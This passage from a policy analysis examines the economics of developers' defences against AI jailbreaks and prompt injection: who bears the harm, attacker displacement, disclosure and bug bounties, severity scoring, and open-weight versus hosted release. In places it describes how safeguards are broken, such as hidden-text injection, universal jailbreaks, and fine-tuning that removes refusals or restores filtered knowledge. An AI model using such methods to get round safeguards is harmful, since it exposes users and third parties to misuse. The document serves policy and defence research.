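The harm that defences do to users can narrow or close the gap between what the developer spends and what would be best for society. If each unit of defence cost the developer 1 and users 3 in blocked work, its full cost to society would be 4. The developer would then count a quarter of the losses and a quarter of the costs, so its choice would be exactly right at every level of erosion. If false alarms cost users more than that, the developer would spend too much. A proposal to make developers pay for harm to outsiders should therefore also consider how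 stricter safeguards affect legitimate users.

The 100 in this example is the loss the developer acts on, which may be larger than its financial loss. Almost all the harm from a biological or chemical weapon would fall on people outside the developer, yet Anthropic built classifiers against such misuse before any government ordered it to. Sharma and colleagues describe this work as part of the company's published commitments on managing the risks of more capable models. Concern for victims, the views of staff and fear of future regulation could raise the loss a developer counts. The shortfall would disappear only if the developer counted the whole 400.

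In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the public-good argument to AI safety in general. They also discuss an exception, in which one member of a group has so much to gain from a public good that it provides the good whatever the others do. They have powerful states in mind, but the reasoning could also apply to a developer whose own business would suffer badly from a major AI-enabled attack.

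### Why customers notice prompt injections more

The victims of a jailbreak are often strangers to the developer, so its customers have little reason to pay more for a model that resists jailbreaks. They also have some reason to avoid a model that refuses more of their own requests. Much of the developer's private return on defences therefore depends on governments, publicity or its own principles, as in the Fable case.

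The victim of a prompt injection is more often a customer, who can complain, demand compensation or change provider, so the developer may bear a larger share of the loss. If it bore 300 of the 400 in the contest example, it would spend 15.3 when the defence was intact and 26.6 when the defence kept a quarter of its effectiveness. The shortfalls would be 2.7 and 5.4, compared with 10 and 20 before. Even if the defence kept only 4 per cent of its effectiveness, the developer would spend 36.6 rather than give up.

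| Effectiveness retained | Society's best spending | Developer bears 100 of 400 | Developer bears 300 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 8 | 15.3 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 12 | 26.6 |
| 0.04 | 50 | 0 | 36.6 |

Customers can press for better defences only if they notice the attacks. A recruiter whose model approves a candidate because of hidden text may think the candidate was good. A firm that discovers an injection may not know whether to blame the company that made the model or the one that built the agent, and each has reason to blame the other. Buyers also struggle to compare defences before an attack, because a product can stop nearly all fixed test attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. The developer may therefore bear a much smaller share of these losses than the customers' contracts suggest.

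When an injection instead harms outsiders, such as strangers who receive fraudulent emails from a hijacked agent, developers face much the same incentive problem in defending against it as they do with jailbreaks.

### Where displaced attackers go

Whether a better defence benefits society depends partly on how attackers respond to it. Suppose three AI models could all give the same harmful help. A jailbreak costs $100 for the weakest, $1,000 for the next and $10,000 for the strongest. A thousand people want the help. Of these, 700 would pay up to $500, 250 up to $5,000 and 50 up to $50,000. At present, all of them can get it by jailbreaking the weakest model.

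If the developer of the strongest model raised the cost of breaking it to $100,000, this would deter nobody, because attackers could still get the help they want from the weakest model for $100. Raising the cost of breaking the weakest model from $100 to $1,000 would deter 700 people. Raising it further to $10,000 would deter nobody else, because attackers could still break the middle model for $1,000.

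The developer of the strongest model might still gain from the improvement. Customers and officials judge a company by its own failures, and a company whose model is very hard to break is less likely to face an order like the one Anthropic received. It might therefore spend millions to prevent jailbreaks that attackers then carry out on another company's model. Spending by the developer of the weakest model would do the most good, but that developer might see little benefit if the victims were strangers. If the other two developers helped improve the weakest model, they couldn't charge those strangers for it.

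Strengthening the best model's defences does reduce harm if that model can do something the others cannot. In the example, if only the strongest model could give the help, raising the cost of a jailbreak from $10,000 to $100,000 would deter the 50 people who would have paid the lower price. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model. A safeguard on that ability could protect many outsiders, but one that blocks work a weaker model would also do may protect hardly anyone. So it matters whether Anthropic was right about the Amazon report.

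Displacement works differently for prompt injections, because the attacker chooses a victim rather than a tool. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono considers attackers who pick the target with the highest expected value, which need not be the weakest one. Suppose a bank's agent can access $1 million and an attack on it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while a shop's agent can access $50,000 and an attack on it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An attack on the bank is worth $100,000 on average and one on the shop $40,000, so the attacker chooses the bank.

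Now suppose the bank could reduce the attacker's chance of success to 3 per cent. Attacking the bank would then be worth only $30,000, so the attacker would turn to the shop. The bank would save $100,000 and the shop would lose $40,000, so together they would gain $60,000 before the cost of the defence. If the defence cost $80,000, the bank would buy it and gain $20,000, but the two firms together would be $20,000 worse off. Bono argues that this effect leads firms to spend too much on private defence, since each is partly paying to send attackers to somebody else.

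A firm can therefore spend too little on protecting outsiders and too much on making itself a less attractive target than other firms in its industry. Displacing attacks may also reduce the harm without removing it. In Bono's analysis, when defenders can connect warning signs from different systems, determined attackers such as foreign states don't give up, but they move to simpler and less powerful methods.

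### Shared weaknesses and shared warnings

One firm's defence can divert attackers to other firms, but it can also protect those firms. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this protective effect in *Interdependent Security* (2003). Their best-known example is an airline that checks its own passengers' bags but also carries unchecked bags transferred from another airline. Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of three linked agents showed that AI agents that exchange messages create the same problem.

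Consider two firms whose agents work together. Without protection, each firm has a 20 per cent chance of a successful direct attack and a 30 per cent chance of an attack arriving through an unprotected partner. Either kind of attack costs the firm 100, but the firm can suffer this loss only once. Protection costs 16. It stops direct attacks and their spread to the partner, but not attacks that come from the partner.

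Protection costs each firm 16. Buying it saves a firm 20 in expected losses if its partner is protected, but only 14 if the partner is unprotected, because the partner may bring in an attack anyway. Each firm therefore buys protection only if it expects the other to do so. Each pays 16 if both buy it, compared with an expected loss of 44 if neither does. Two firms that distrust each other's security can still remain unprotected, even though both would be better off if they both bought protection.

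Adaptation can stop the firms from reaching the better outcome. Suppose attackers learn to get past a fifth of the protection, both against direct attacks and against spread to a partner. A firm with a protected partner would then save only about 15 by buying protection, less than the 16 it costs, so neither firm would buy it. Yet if both did, each firm's spending and expected losses would total about 26, still far less than the 44 when neither does. Adaptation therefore causes underinvestment here even though every loss falls on one of the two firms making the decision.

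Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study large groups of agents that use the same underlying model. They find that firms spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is proportional to how far an attack on one firm can spread through the system. Adding more agents does not dilute the risk, because a weakness in the shared model can affect them all at once. They distinguish detection, which firms must keep improving as attackers improve, from removing an agent's ability to take a catastrophic action, which works however capable the attacker becomes. The paper is preliminary and uses illustrative numbers, but it suggests that even the defences least affected by adaptation may be underfunded, because so much of their benefit goes to other firms.

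Firms can also help each other by sharing warnings. Bono points out that some attacks form a pattern visible only in the records of many organisations. Suppose it costs a firm $15,000 to prepare and share its warnings, and they are worth $10,000 to each of five firms, including the one that shares them. The firm would lose $5,000 by sharing, although the five firms together would gain $35,000. Shared threat information is a public good, so Bono expects firms to share too little of it and invest too much in private defence. He makes an economic argument for both claims but acknowledges that he has not proved them in a model with many defenders. A developer may also worry that its warnings will help competitors or reveal its own weaknesses.

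### Competition between developers

Safeguards take engineers and computing power that a developer could otherwise use to make its next model more capable. Anthropic, for instance, moved staff from other teams to work on Fable's safeguards. If the first company to reach a new level of capability wins most of the customers, a developer may lose more by falling behind than it gains from a better defence.

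*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would harm everybody. When the same total resources are divided among more companies, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

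Once the number of companies racing to build AGI passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another company, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each company more resources can make development safer when there are few companies, because some of the money goes into safety, but it makes catastrophe more likely when there are many.

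Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors then slow down too. But in the model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals only partly match a company's slowdown, so the total risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all of them.

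Gan's model also suggests that making developers bear the full harm of their decisions would not be enough. In the model, three companies with AI that can automate machine learning engineering race to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and also wants to finish first. In an illustrative scenario, they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

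Gan estimates how much of that difference in risk comes from the race for first place and how much from danger the companies do not count. The split depends on which cause he removes first, so he averages over both orders and attributes 65 per cent to the race. The race's share is 44 per cent in a scenario where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 per cent. Extra safety research reduces risk less than slowing down does. In the first scenario, raising safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of every company's computing lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 per cent.

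A little experimental evidence suggests that competition affects people's choices in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants did not face a company's legal duties or the risk of losing its customers, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in the industry.

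These studies concern catastrophic accidents and loss of control over AI more than jailbreaks and prompt injections. The effect they describe may be weaker, or even reversed, for ordinary safeguards. A bank choosing an agent may prefer the supplier with better protection against injections, so competition can reward that defence. A safeguard against jailbreaks attracts fewer customers, and it can lose some if it delays a release or blocks legitimate work. Competition is therefore more likely to reduce spending on defences that protect third parties than on those that protect paying customers.

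## How does publishing attacks and defences change the incentive to defend?

A developer's benefit from a defence depends partly on what other people know about it. Researchers publish attacks, developers publish descriptions of their defences, and testing organisations publish scores that rank models by how hard they are to break. Attackers, rival developers and customers can each learn something different from these publications.

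| What someone publishes | What attackers learn | What rivals learn | What customers and officials learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack | A method that works until the developer repairs the weakness | Their own models may share the weakness | The defence failed |
| A defence | What they have to get around | How to build the same protection | What kind of protection the product has |
| A score | Which model is easiest to break | How they compare with others | Which product is safer |

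Publishing an attack usually gives the developer more reason to make a quick repair. A defence can become less valuable to its inventor once it is published, because rivals can use it for free and attackers can study it. Publishing a system's security score can give its developer more reason to defend it if customers or officials act on the score.

### Publishing an attack

Suppose a few criminals are using a jailbreak that does $10,000 of harm a day, and the developer bears a fifth of that harm. A researcher then discovers the same jailbreak. The developer can fix the weakness in five days for $100,000 or in 30 days for $20,000. If the researcher publishes the jailbreak before the developer fixes the weakness, enough people will copy it to raise the daily harm tenfold.

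| What the researcher does | Developer's choice | Harm before repair | Harm plus cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only the developer and never publishes | Slow repair | $300,000 | $320,000 |
| Publishes at once | Quick repair | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Tells the developer and publishes after ten days | Quick repair | $50,000 | $150,000 |

If the jailbreak stays secret, the quick repair would save the developer $50,000 in losses but cost an extra $80,000, so the developer chooses the slow one. Immediate publication makes the quick repair worthwhile, but five days of widespread misuse do more harm than 30 days of limited misuse. The private report with a deadline works best because the developer acts quickly for fear of publication, and the jailbreak no longer works by the time everyone can read about it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

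The example assumes that the repair also stops close variants of the jailbreak. If it doesn't, publication can help attackers even after the repair. Suppose attackers normally need 20 days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the developer needs five days to block it. The system is then open to attack 20 per cent of the time. If published examples cut the search to one day, the system is open to attack 83 per cent of the time.

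In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most if they can use a method but would not have discovered it themselves, and little otherwise. Defenders gain if an effective fix exists, if publication leads more people to look for it, and if it is easy to install everywhere.

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research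 will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

They had in mind research that people could misuse, such as text generators, not jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is like a software flaw in that the developer can install a fix for all users at once. But the fix may block only the reported version, as the UK AI Security Institute's repeated breaks of GPT-5.6 suggest. The case for publishing jailbreaks is therefore weaker than for publishing software flaws, though probably stronger than for the voice fraud.

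Supporters of openness reply that secrecy rarely lasts. After OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own to show how easily others could do so. Jailbreaks may be even easier to rediscover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If attackers can find such jailbreaks themselves, publishing one gives them little, though repairing one also achieves little when so many others remain.

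Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many less skilled people need a researcher's help even if a state does not. They also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say a researcher should ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

### What happened with software flaws

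In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured whether publicly disclosing software flaws makes companies fix them sooner. They combined records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and the security site SecurityFocus. Disclosure raised a company's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

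If that chance stays constant over time, multiplying it by 2.5 reduces an average wait of 50 days to 20. Publication would then reduce total harm before the patch only if it multiplied daily harm by less than 2.5. In the jailbreak example, it multiplied daily harm by ten.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyses the study's data from 2001 to 2003, notes that publicly disclosed flaws waited longer for a patch, probably because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the post estimates that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer, with a gap of around 90 per cent for mild flaws but only 13 per cent for severe ones. A second version of the analysis gave an overall figure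 of 63 per cent, and the post describes the first model's fit as very poor. If the pattern is real, embarrassment mainly speeds up repairs that companies would otherwise neglect. It might do less to speed up the fix for a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, which a developer would probably treat as urgent anyway.

Publicity also changes what attackers do. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change their total number. The effect was greater when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overstretched defenders.

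A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a publicly known flaw reduced attacks, while patching an unknown one caused a spike in attacks that gradually declined. Attackers can presumably learn from the patch and attack users who have not installed it. The developer of a hosted AI model has an advantage because users cannot postpone the update. However, these studies predate jailbreaks, and most of the flaws they cover had a patch that worked. The studies support repair deadlines more strongly than immediate publication.

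### Publishing a defence

Published defences are easy to copy, which spreads their benefits but can discourage inventors. Suppose a defence costs $6 million to invent and would save each of four developers $2 million. Together they would make a net gain of $2 million, but none would pay for it alone. If the defence protected customers from prompt injections, a developer that kept it secret might also win $5 million of business from its rivals, for a net gain of $1 million. If the developer published the defence, rivals could copy it and keep that business.

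Developers have published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic described both generations of its jailbreak classifiers in public papers, and researchers at Google published CaMeL, which protects an agent's own users from injection. The inventor of an injection defence gives up more by publishing it, because it attracts more customers than a jailbreak defence does. But researchers may want credit for their work even when their employer would profit from secrecy.

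A published defence does the most good when the developer of the least defended model copies it, because attackers who can get the same help from several models use that one. Publishing the best-defended model's defence would let the developer of the least defended model adopt it without paying for the research, though it would still have to pay to run it.

A drawback of publishing a defence is that the products that copy it share the same weakness. Suppose learning to beat the defence costs an attacker $40,000 and is worth $15,000 for each product that uses it. The effort is worthwhile if four products use the defence, but not if only one does. Each developer that copies the defence can therefore make it less effective for the others, just as each user of an antibiotic can.

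Attackers can also practise on a published defence. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, along with a system to detect them. When they used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing a filter's design and keeping the trained filter private. Publishing structural defences such as CaMeL weakens them less.

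Openness also lets outsiders discover when a defence does not work. Without independent tests like those by Nasr and colleagues, other developers might copy weak defences and customers might rely on them.

### Publishing a score

Customers won't pay more for a safer product if they can't tell which product is safer. Suppose a defence against prompt injection would cost a developer $3 million, and its customers would together pay $5 million more for a product that had it. If customers can't check whether a product has the defence, the developer earns nothing extra and does not build it. If they could check using a reliable score, the developer could build the defence and gain $2 million.

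The score has to come from adaptive attacks, because a developer can score well on a fixed set of attacks just by blocking those attacks. A score based on the cost of finding a new jailbreak, such as the one in the AI Security Leaderboard, is harder to game this way, but testing costs more and has to be repeated as attackers learn.

Scores also show attackers which model is easiest to break. That may increase attacks on the weakest model, but skilled attackers can often find it anyway by trying several. The developer of that model has the most to lose from a published ranking, and improving its defences would protect the most people. But publicity will have little effect on the developer if its customers don't care about harm to strangers.

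### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Coordinated disclosure works only if the researcher can reach the developer. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36 per cent), and only 48 mentioned flaws specific to AI. Among the policies that addressed such flaws, prompt injection was eligible in 71 per cent and jailbreaking in only 27 per cent.

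The difference fits the earlier argument about who bears the harm, since injections hurt customers and jailbreaks mostly hurt strangers. A technical explanation is also possible, because an injection that leaks data breaks an ordinary security rule, whereas a company may see a harmful answer as a problem with the model's content. Piao and colleagues found that most of the public incidents they examined concerned content, while company policies and academic research focused on technical flaws.

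According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run reward programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from discussing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

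These agreements keep dangerous methods from spreading before a repair, but they also prevent the researcher from setting a deadline. Without a deadline, the developer in the earlier example chooses the slow repair. An agreement that expired after a fixed period would keep the protection while again putting pressure on the developer to make the repair quickly.

Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms. Anyone can submit without signing an NDA, researchers may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they can tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's action against Fable 5. Anthropic may also think information about biological weapons is more dangerous to release.

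Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method and no guarantee of a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, because some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a developer can block one class quickly and still have no general solution. But slow repairs are a better reason for a longer deadline than for having no channel for reports.

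SpaceXAI directs reports of model problems to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Developers that do accept reports judge the severity themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. They have reason to rate it low, because admitting that somebody found a universal jailbreak harms their reputation. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. He says that even where it has personal contacts, developers dispute the severity of its findings and do not guarantee that they will act on them.

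Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be another reason developers don't answer jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of its models' risks could help people sue it for negligence. As evidence that liability worries developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill that would limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later backed away from the bill. None of this shows that any developer ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons. Ignoring a report could also look bad in court, because the sender keeps a copy.

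FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper would probably both benefit from paid reporting channels, because FAR.AI's work includes testing for OpenAI and for governments, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself. The programme terms they describe are easy to check, but their explanations of developers' behaviour are less certain.

### Bounties as a price for attacks

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a weakness, so it sets the price a developer will pay for an attack. The table shows prices and conditions from around mid-2026, taken from Barton-Cooper and Gleave and from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

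| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | New jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | Up to $35,000 | Application or invitation; NDA |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that works on all five test questions | $25,000 | Application; NDA; GPT-5.5 in one product only; open about three months |
| OpenAI, general safety | Harmful behaviour by agents, including through prompt injection | $250 or more | Must work at least half the time; excludes disallowed answers |
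| Google, AI products | Harmful actions and data leaks, among others | Up to $20,000 | Excludes jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone; no NDA |

Bounties can be cheap for developers, who pay only for successful attacks. Paying people $200 an hour for the 4,700 hours they spent attacking Anthropic's early classifiers would have cost $940,000, far more than the top prize of $15,000. Piao and colleagues cite research finding that bounties for ordinary software brought in more reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work.

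As defences improve, prizes for breaking them have to rise to attract the same effort. A $25,000 prize would be worth more than $4,000 an hour to someone who could find a universal jailbreak in six hours, as the UK institute's experts did for GPT-5.5. If the work took 500 hours and only one researcher in five succeeded, the same prize would be worth $10 an hour on average. Anthropic's top prize rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, and has since risen to $35,000.

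An unclaimed prize doesn't prove that a model is secure, because people may not have tried to win it. OpenAI's general safety programme had rewarded only six reports when the forum post appeared, and its average payment over the previous three months was the minimum of $250. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but few people may know about the programme, and OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly. The post also criticises the requirement that an attack work at least half the time, since a terrorist group might need only one success.

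A developer that considers only its own losses will pay less for a vulnerability report than the report is worth to society. If a report would prevent $1 million of harm and the developer would bear a fifth of it, the developer will pay at most $200,000. A criminal buyer might offer more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell jailbreaks on the black market.

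### A shared scale for severity

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
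- how easily an attacker can obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores CJS-0 regardless of the other three measures. Otherwise, the scores on the measures add up to a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. This limits how far a developer can play down a report, although someone still has to score each measure.

Because a jailbreak's severity is judged against existing tools, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. It would have scored high in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every security scanner now detects it.

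This is a sensible way to judge how much harm one developer can prevent alone, but it could leave a shared weakness unrepaired. If jailbreaks of three models all gave the same help, each developer could score the jailbreak of its own model at zero because the other two were available. Repairing all three might still prevent a great deal of harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what the whole field should do also applies here.

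Publication also affects the score directly. A public jailbreak gets the maximum points for how easily attackers can obtain it, while one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can get zero. The lower score reflects a lower immediate risk. But Anthropic intends to use the draft scale, which covers only cybersecurity, to decide how it responds to each jailbreak, and promises to begin temporary countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. A researcher who keeps a jailbreak confidential may therefore wait longer for a repair than one who publishes it.

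### Whether sharing cures free-riding

Many jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, so developers could save money by sharing what they find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much these members use the agreement.

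Outside researchers face a similar problem, since they may have to send the same finding to many companies in different formats. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audits 12 existing reporting systems and finds that organisations rarely share the reports they receive with others who need them. The team also consulted 49 experts and built an open-source tool that sends one report to several recipients. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive the tool's reports when it launched in July 2026, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

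One of the tool's routes leads to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC specialists will review reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an identification number in the public catalogue that security teams already use. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had earlier proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI, and Myers reported they were discussing a pilot with partners.

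Sharing findings avoids duplicated work, but it can make free-riding worse. Suppose three developers' models have the same weakness. Finding it costs $300,000, and knowing about it saves each developer $400,000. Without sharing, each developer pays for its own search and gains $100,000. If they agree to share whatever they find, only one needs to search. That developer still gains $100,000, but the other two gain $400,000 each, so all three may wait for somebody else to search.

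Sharing the cost of a search removes the reason to wait. If each developer pays $100,000 towards one search, each gains $300,000. Joint payment would work even if the finding saved each developer only $200,000, too little for any of them to search alone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that could share costs this way. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer under a temporary embargo, and pay researchers from a fund that the developers pay into.

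Even a joint fund would not make developers count the harm to strangers, so it would still pay too little for some reports.

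## How does the way a model is released change the incentive to defend?

A jailbreak report helps only if somebody can still repair the model. A developer can repair a model it hosts on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. In a staged release, the developer hosts the model but at first gives access only to vetted users, often so that these users can prepare for what attackers might later do with it.

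| | Hosted | Open-weight | Staged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer patch the safeguards? | Yes, for everyone at once | Only in new versions; old copies stay the same | Yes, and before the public arrives |
| Can it watch for attacks? | Yes | Not on other people's computers | Yes, with fewer users to watch |
| Can it exclude a user? | Yes, though the person may open another account | No | Yes, since it chooses who gets in |
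| Can it earn from better protection? | Yes, if customers or officials value it | Rarely, since others can run the model without paying | Partly; it gives up early sales but may be able to offer a riskier model |

### Hosted models and defence as a service

The developer of a hosted model can keep updating a defence after release, which can make the defence worth building even if attackers soon break the first version. Suppose a defence costs $4 million to build and is worth $1 million a month to the developer while it works. Attackers break it after three months, and the model stays on sale for 18 months. If the developer couldn't update the defence, it would spend $4 million to get $3 million of benefit, so it wouldn't build the defence. If it could keep the defence working from the fourth month for $200,000 a month, it would spend $7 million in total and get $18 million of benefit.

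However, protection lasts only while the developer has a reason to keep paying for it. As customers move to newer models, protecting the old one may become worth less than $200,000 a month to the developer. Third parties would still be at risk from anyone who jailbroke it. The developer could remove that risk by withdrawing the old model, but would lose its remaining sales.

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the US think tank CNAS, says that safeguards need continual investment as models improve, and that each firm decides how much to spend. It predicts that businesses and governments will demand more safety and security than consumers, who often know less about the risks and do not bear all of them. A developer that sells mainly to businesses may therefore have more reason to keep paying for safeguards.

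Hosting also lets a developer treat users differently. A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish a security researcher from a criminal. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes giving answers that could help either one only to verified users. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 security questions a day, of which 950 come from professionals and 50 are harmful. If the developer could verify the professionals who ask 800 of these questions, it could answer them and still block the harmful ones. The developer would then lose fewer sales by keeping the filter strict, so it would have more reason to do so. Nobody has tested this high-level proposal as a complete system, and it would give attackers a reason to steal or fake verified accounts.

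### Why nobody can recall an open model's defence

Developers can't provide this continuing service for an open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, a developer that releases the weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, control access or withdraw the model. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes the model refuse, and can run it without the developer's classifiers. The developer can publish a better-defended version later, but attackers can keep the old one. In the example above, the developer would get only three months of protection for $4 million.

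Attackers, meanwhile, keep learning. Whatever one of them discovers about the published model works on every copy for as long as somebody keeps one.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 trends report that its experts took about 20 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model and about five hours for a well-defended hosted one. The claim in the summary of Davies's talk that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise comes from these figures, though the report's own chart labels the gap only as "+10x".

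The 15-fold figure compares expert time, not attack success rates or harm. Hosting alone does not explain the gap, because experts broke less well-defended hosted models about as quickly as open ones. But the figure leaves out what happens after the first break. If a hosted model's developer blocked ten jailbreaks in turn and each took five hours to find, attackers would need 50 hours to get in ten times. On the open model, a jailbreak found in 20 minutes would keep working indefinitely, so the ratio would be 150.

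The developer of an open model also earns little from better protection. Other companies can run the model without paying, and anyone who dislikes the safeguards can remove them. The developer may still spend something on protection because it cares about its reputation or potential victims.

### Safeguards built into the model

A developer can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text about biology that could help people make weapons, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text and kept their general abilities.

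Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by about a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. Some harmful knowledge remained, so a developer would still need other safeguards.

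Models that learn from DNA and protein sequences have given less encouraging results. Developers of open models such as Evo 2 filter their data to prevent misuse (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*). But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, the study behind that article, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the missing knowledge in some cases. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for open protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. These results may differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* because the models are of a different kind, so filtering that works for language models may not work for other models.

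Filtering training data makes defence a one-time investment again. The developer has to decide before training which knowledge is dangerous, and may have to train a new model if it decides wrongly. A successful filter can still deter people who would have copied a jailbreak but lack the data and skill to retrain a model. However, one skilled attacker can restore the knowledge and publish the retrained model for everyone else. Filtering is probably harder to use in cybersecurity, where people need much the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it.

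### What defenders gain from openness

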